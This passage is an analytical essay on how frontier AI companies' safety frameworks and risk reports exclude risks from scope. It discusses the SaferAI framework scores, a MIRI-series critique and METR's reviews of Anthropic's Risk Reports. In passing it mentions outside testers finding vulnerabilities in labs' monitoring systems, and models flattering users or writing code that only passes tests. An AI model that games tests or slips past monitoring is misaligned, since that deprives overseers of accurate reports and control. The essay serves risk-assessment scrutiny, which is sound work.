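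Something like this happened on the feedback platforms, where a single setting meant for internal use turned off both the filters and the logging that might have revealed the problem. Monitoring can fail too. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outside testers attacked the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities in both. A company that relies on its monitoring throughout a risk report has to account somewhere for failures like these.

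### Twelve frameworks scored against older industries

A company is more likely to catch an omission if its framework requires it to look for risks that aren't already on its list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checks for this requirement, among other things. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, and they scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement.

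Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the overall score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
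| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on fixed categories such as weapons and hacking. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might notice when two departments have each left the same problem to the other.

Every company also scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the largest risk it is willing to accept. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. They recommend setting a maximum risk first, then setting capability thresholds and safeguard requirements that together keep the risk below it. In the example above, a company with a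 published limit of 10 units would have to say whether the limit applied to the 4 units in scope or to all 19.

The scores measure documents rather than conduct, so a company might search for new risks more or less thoroughly than its framework suggests. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledged that scoring involves judgment. They thought low scores might be natural in such a young field. Several companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since changed their frameworks. The study is therefore good evidence that the 2025 frameworks gave companies few ways to discover what they had left out, but it can't show how large the omitted risks were.

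### Can a company exclude a risk because it doesn't understand it?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more hostile version of the criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote the paper for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, but the views are their own. They believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, though their point about scope doesn't depend on that belief.

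Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, most of them from early 2025, though they used the 2023 version of OpenAI's. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company considered acceptable, or described a process for estimating the risk from known and unknown pathways before and after safeguards. The companies had mostly tried to list dangers and guard against each one. Collman and colleagues compare this to crossing a minefield with a plan only for the mines you can detect.

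Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025, which left persuasion out of its commitments because Anthropic didn't yet understand the risk well enough. The same policy promised a "compelling case" that no threat model it had left out carried a substantial amount of risk. Collman and colleagues argue that these positions are inconsistent. A company can justify leaving out extreme persuasion by showing that the risk is below some stated percentage, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the risk.

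They also want the case to cover all the unevaluated threats combined, which is a stricter test than Anthropic's wording. If the 15 excluded units in the example came from 30 separate pathways of half a unit each, the company could correctly call each pathway insubstantial, even though together they would be almost four times the risk left inside the scope.

Companies could object that any number they published would be a guess, and that critics would attack it. Collman and colleagues reply that letting others challenge the estimate is largely the purpose of publishing it. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. NASA has far more historical data, though. An honest estimate for persuasion might range from 0.1 to 50 units. That range would be almost useless for planning, but it would show that the company had no basis for calling the risk low.

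### METR doubted the evidence but accepted the conclusion

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a direct test, because METR could compare the company's reasoning with other evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

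METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

METR also objected to the scope of Anthropic's argument, which focused on full automation and left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do all of the work. That partial acceleration could also contribute to the danger, so the section on this threat omitted part of it.

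METR agreed that the risk was very low because by May it also had the results of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

The pattern seems to have continued with the August report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed its account of misaligned models for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. thezvi summarized METR's position as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk was low. In November, METR reached a similar view of the section on automated research.

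These reviews are evidence against the stronger criticism, that a gap in an assessment indicates serious hidden danger. In the case where METR explained the gap most clearly, filling it did not change the conclusion. But METR could fill it partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. For a model that only the developer's staff can use, a lack of public reports would not be evidence of safety. METR also reviewed one threat at a time, so its agreement about automated research does not extend to weapons or to anything the Risk Reports leave out.

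### What if the excluded risks are small?

The worked example depends heavily on the 15 excluded units, and a defender of the frameworks can reasonably ask where that number came from. With a smaller figure, the reported reduction of 90 percent is close to the truth:

| Excluded risk | Total after safeguards | Real reduction | Share of remaining risk that is outside the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 88% | 20% |
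| 5 | 9 | 80% | 56% |
| 15 | 19 | 65% | 79% |
| 40 | 44 | 45% | 91% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real company. If a framework's categories are well chosen, the excluded risk should be small, nearer the top of the table. But it has to be small compared with the 4 units of covered risk left after safeguards, not the original 40. An excluded risk of 5 units is an eighth of the original covered risk but more than half of the total risk that remains.

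Other policies may also reduce the excluded risks. Anthropic, for instance, restricts hacking even though its framework has no cyber threshold. If measures like these cut the 15 units to 3, the total after safeguards would be 7 and the real reduction 87 percent. This argument holds only to the extent that the company can identify the other policy and give evidence that it works, and a usage policy that bans something is weak evidence by itself. A company with such evidence could include it in the risk report, even if it didn't want the stricter duties that come with a threshold.

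Some reports do state an overall level of risk. Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible." In August it raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low. The Next Web reports that the change reflected uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and that the company maintained its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Senior people at the company disagreed about the change. Raising a rating because the argument might have missed something is a sensible way to allow for unknown risks, and few companies have done it publicly.

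These ratings are still narrower than they sound. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the August report rates overall risk separately for each type of threat. The three main types are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A reader can't add "low" to "very low" to get a total, and none of the three covers a criminal using the model to hack a hospital.

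### Does a wider scope make the assessment worse?

A company with 600 hours of expert time for an assessment can spend 200 hours on each of three pathways, but only 20 on each of 30. Twenty hours may not be enough to learn anything new about a pathway. Stelling and colleagues accepted the same trade-off when they chose "depth over breadth" and scored only the frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute's index covers many other safety practices.

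That is a good argument against examining every risk in equal detail, but a much weaker one against roughly estimating the risks that don't get a full examination. The company could spend 540 hours on the three main pathways and divide another 60 among the other 27, giving each of those a little over two hours. Two hours isn't enough to determine how dangerous a pathway is, but it might be enough to notice that one looks riskier than expected and should get a full examination next time.

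### Listing the exclusions and putting a limit on each

Collman and colleagues' test for persuasion suggests a general remedy, which is to publish each exclusion with the reason for it and an upper bound on the risk. For the company in the example, this might look as follows:

| Part of the total | Reason for leaving it out | Company's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Covered pathways, after safeguards | Included | 4 units |
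| Theft by well-placed insiders | Few employees have the access | At most 8 units |
| Persuasion and other excluded pathways | No reliable test | At most 12 units |
| Total | | At most 24 units |

The true figure is 19, so the bounds are loose, but they're more informative than the 4 alone. An outsider who thinks insiders are more dangerous than that can now dispute a specific number. The list also shows the company where more work would help most, because it can learn or save much more by working on the 12 units than on the 4. If the details would help attackers, the company could publish only the total.

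In its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) named related problems that it was leaving out, such as models flattering users or writing code that only passes the tests, and set out when a later model would fall under the same analysis. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic included a section on considerations outside the scope of the misalignment assessment and argued separately that its threat modeling was sufficient. Anthropic stated these bounds in words, and no company appears to have published a numerical bound on a risk that its framework excludes.

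A list can include only what somebody has thought of, so it also needs an allowance for the unknown. Collman and colleagues describe how investigators in the petroleum industry use accidents and near misses to move risks from an "unknown" category to a "known" one, where managers must sign off on them or plan a response. Anthropic did something similar when it investigated the feedback platforms and corrected its February rating. A company could use a record of such corrections to estimate how much its next assessment is likely to miss.

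Anthropic also had a model check the August report. It gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything, The Next Web reports. The model's review, completed in 24 minutes, called the section candid overall but one part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports." It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The check found real omissions, but a Claude model has an obvious conflict of interest in judging the risk from Claude models, as the review noted.

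Outside reviewers have less of a conflict of interest, but they depend on the company for access. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. For the November review, METR had wider access, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could also disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything redacted. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on its cooperation. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but at its own discretion, whereas bank examiners work under rigorous standards of independence.

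METR has also tried an assessment that no single company defined. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This assessment needed a scope clause too. The report has a heading for indirect undermining of human control as "not in scope," according to URIBurner's online summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report each covered a section that Anthropic had already defined, so neither looked for threats that the whole report had left out.
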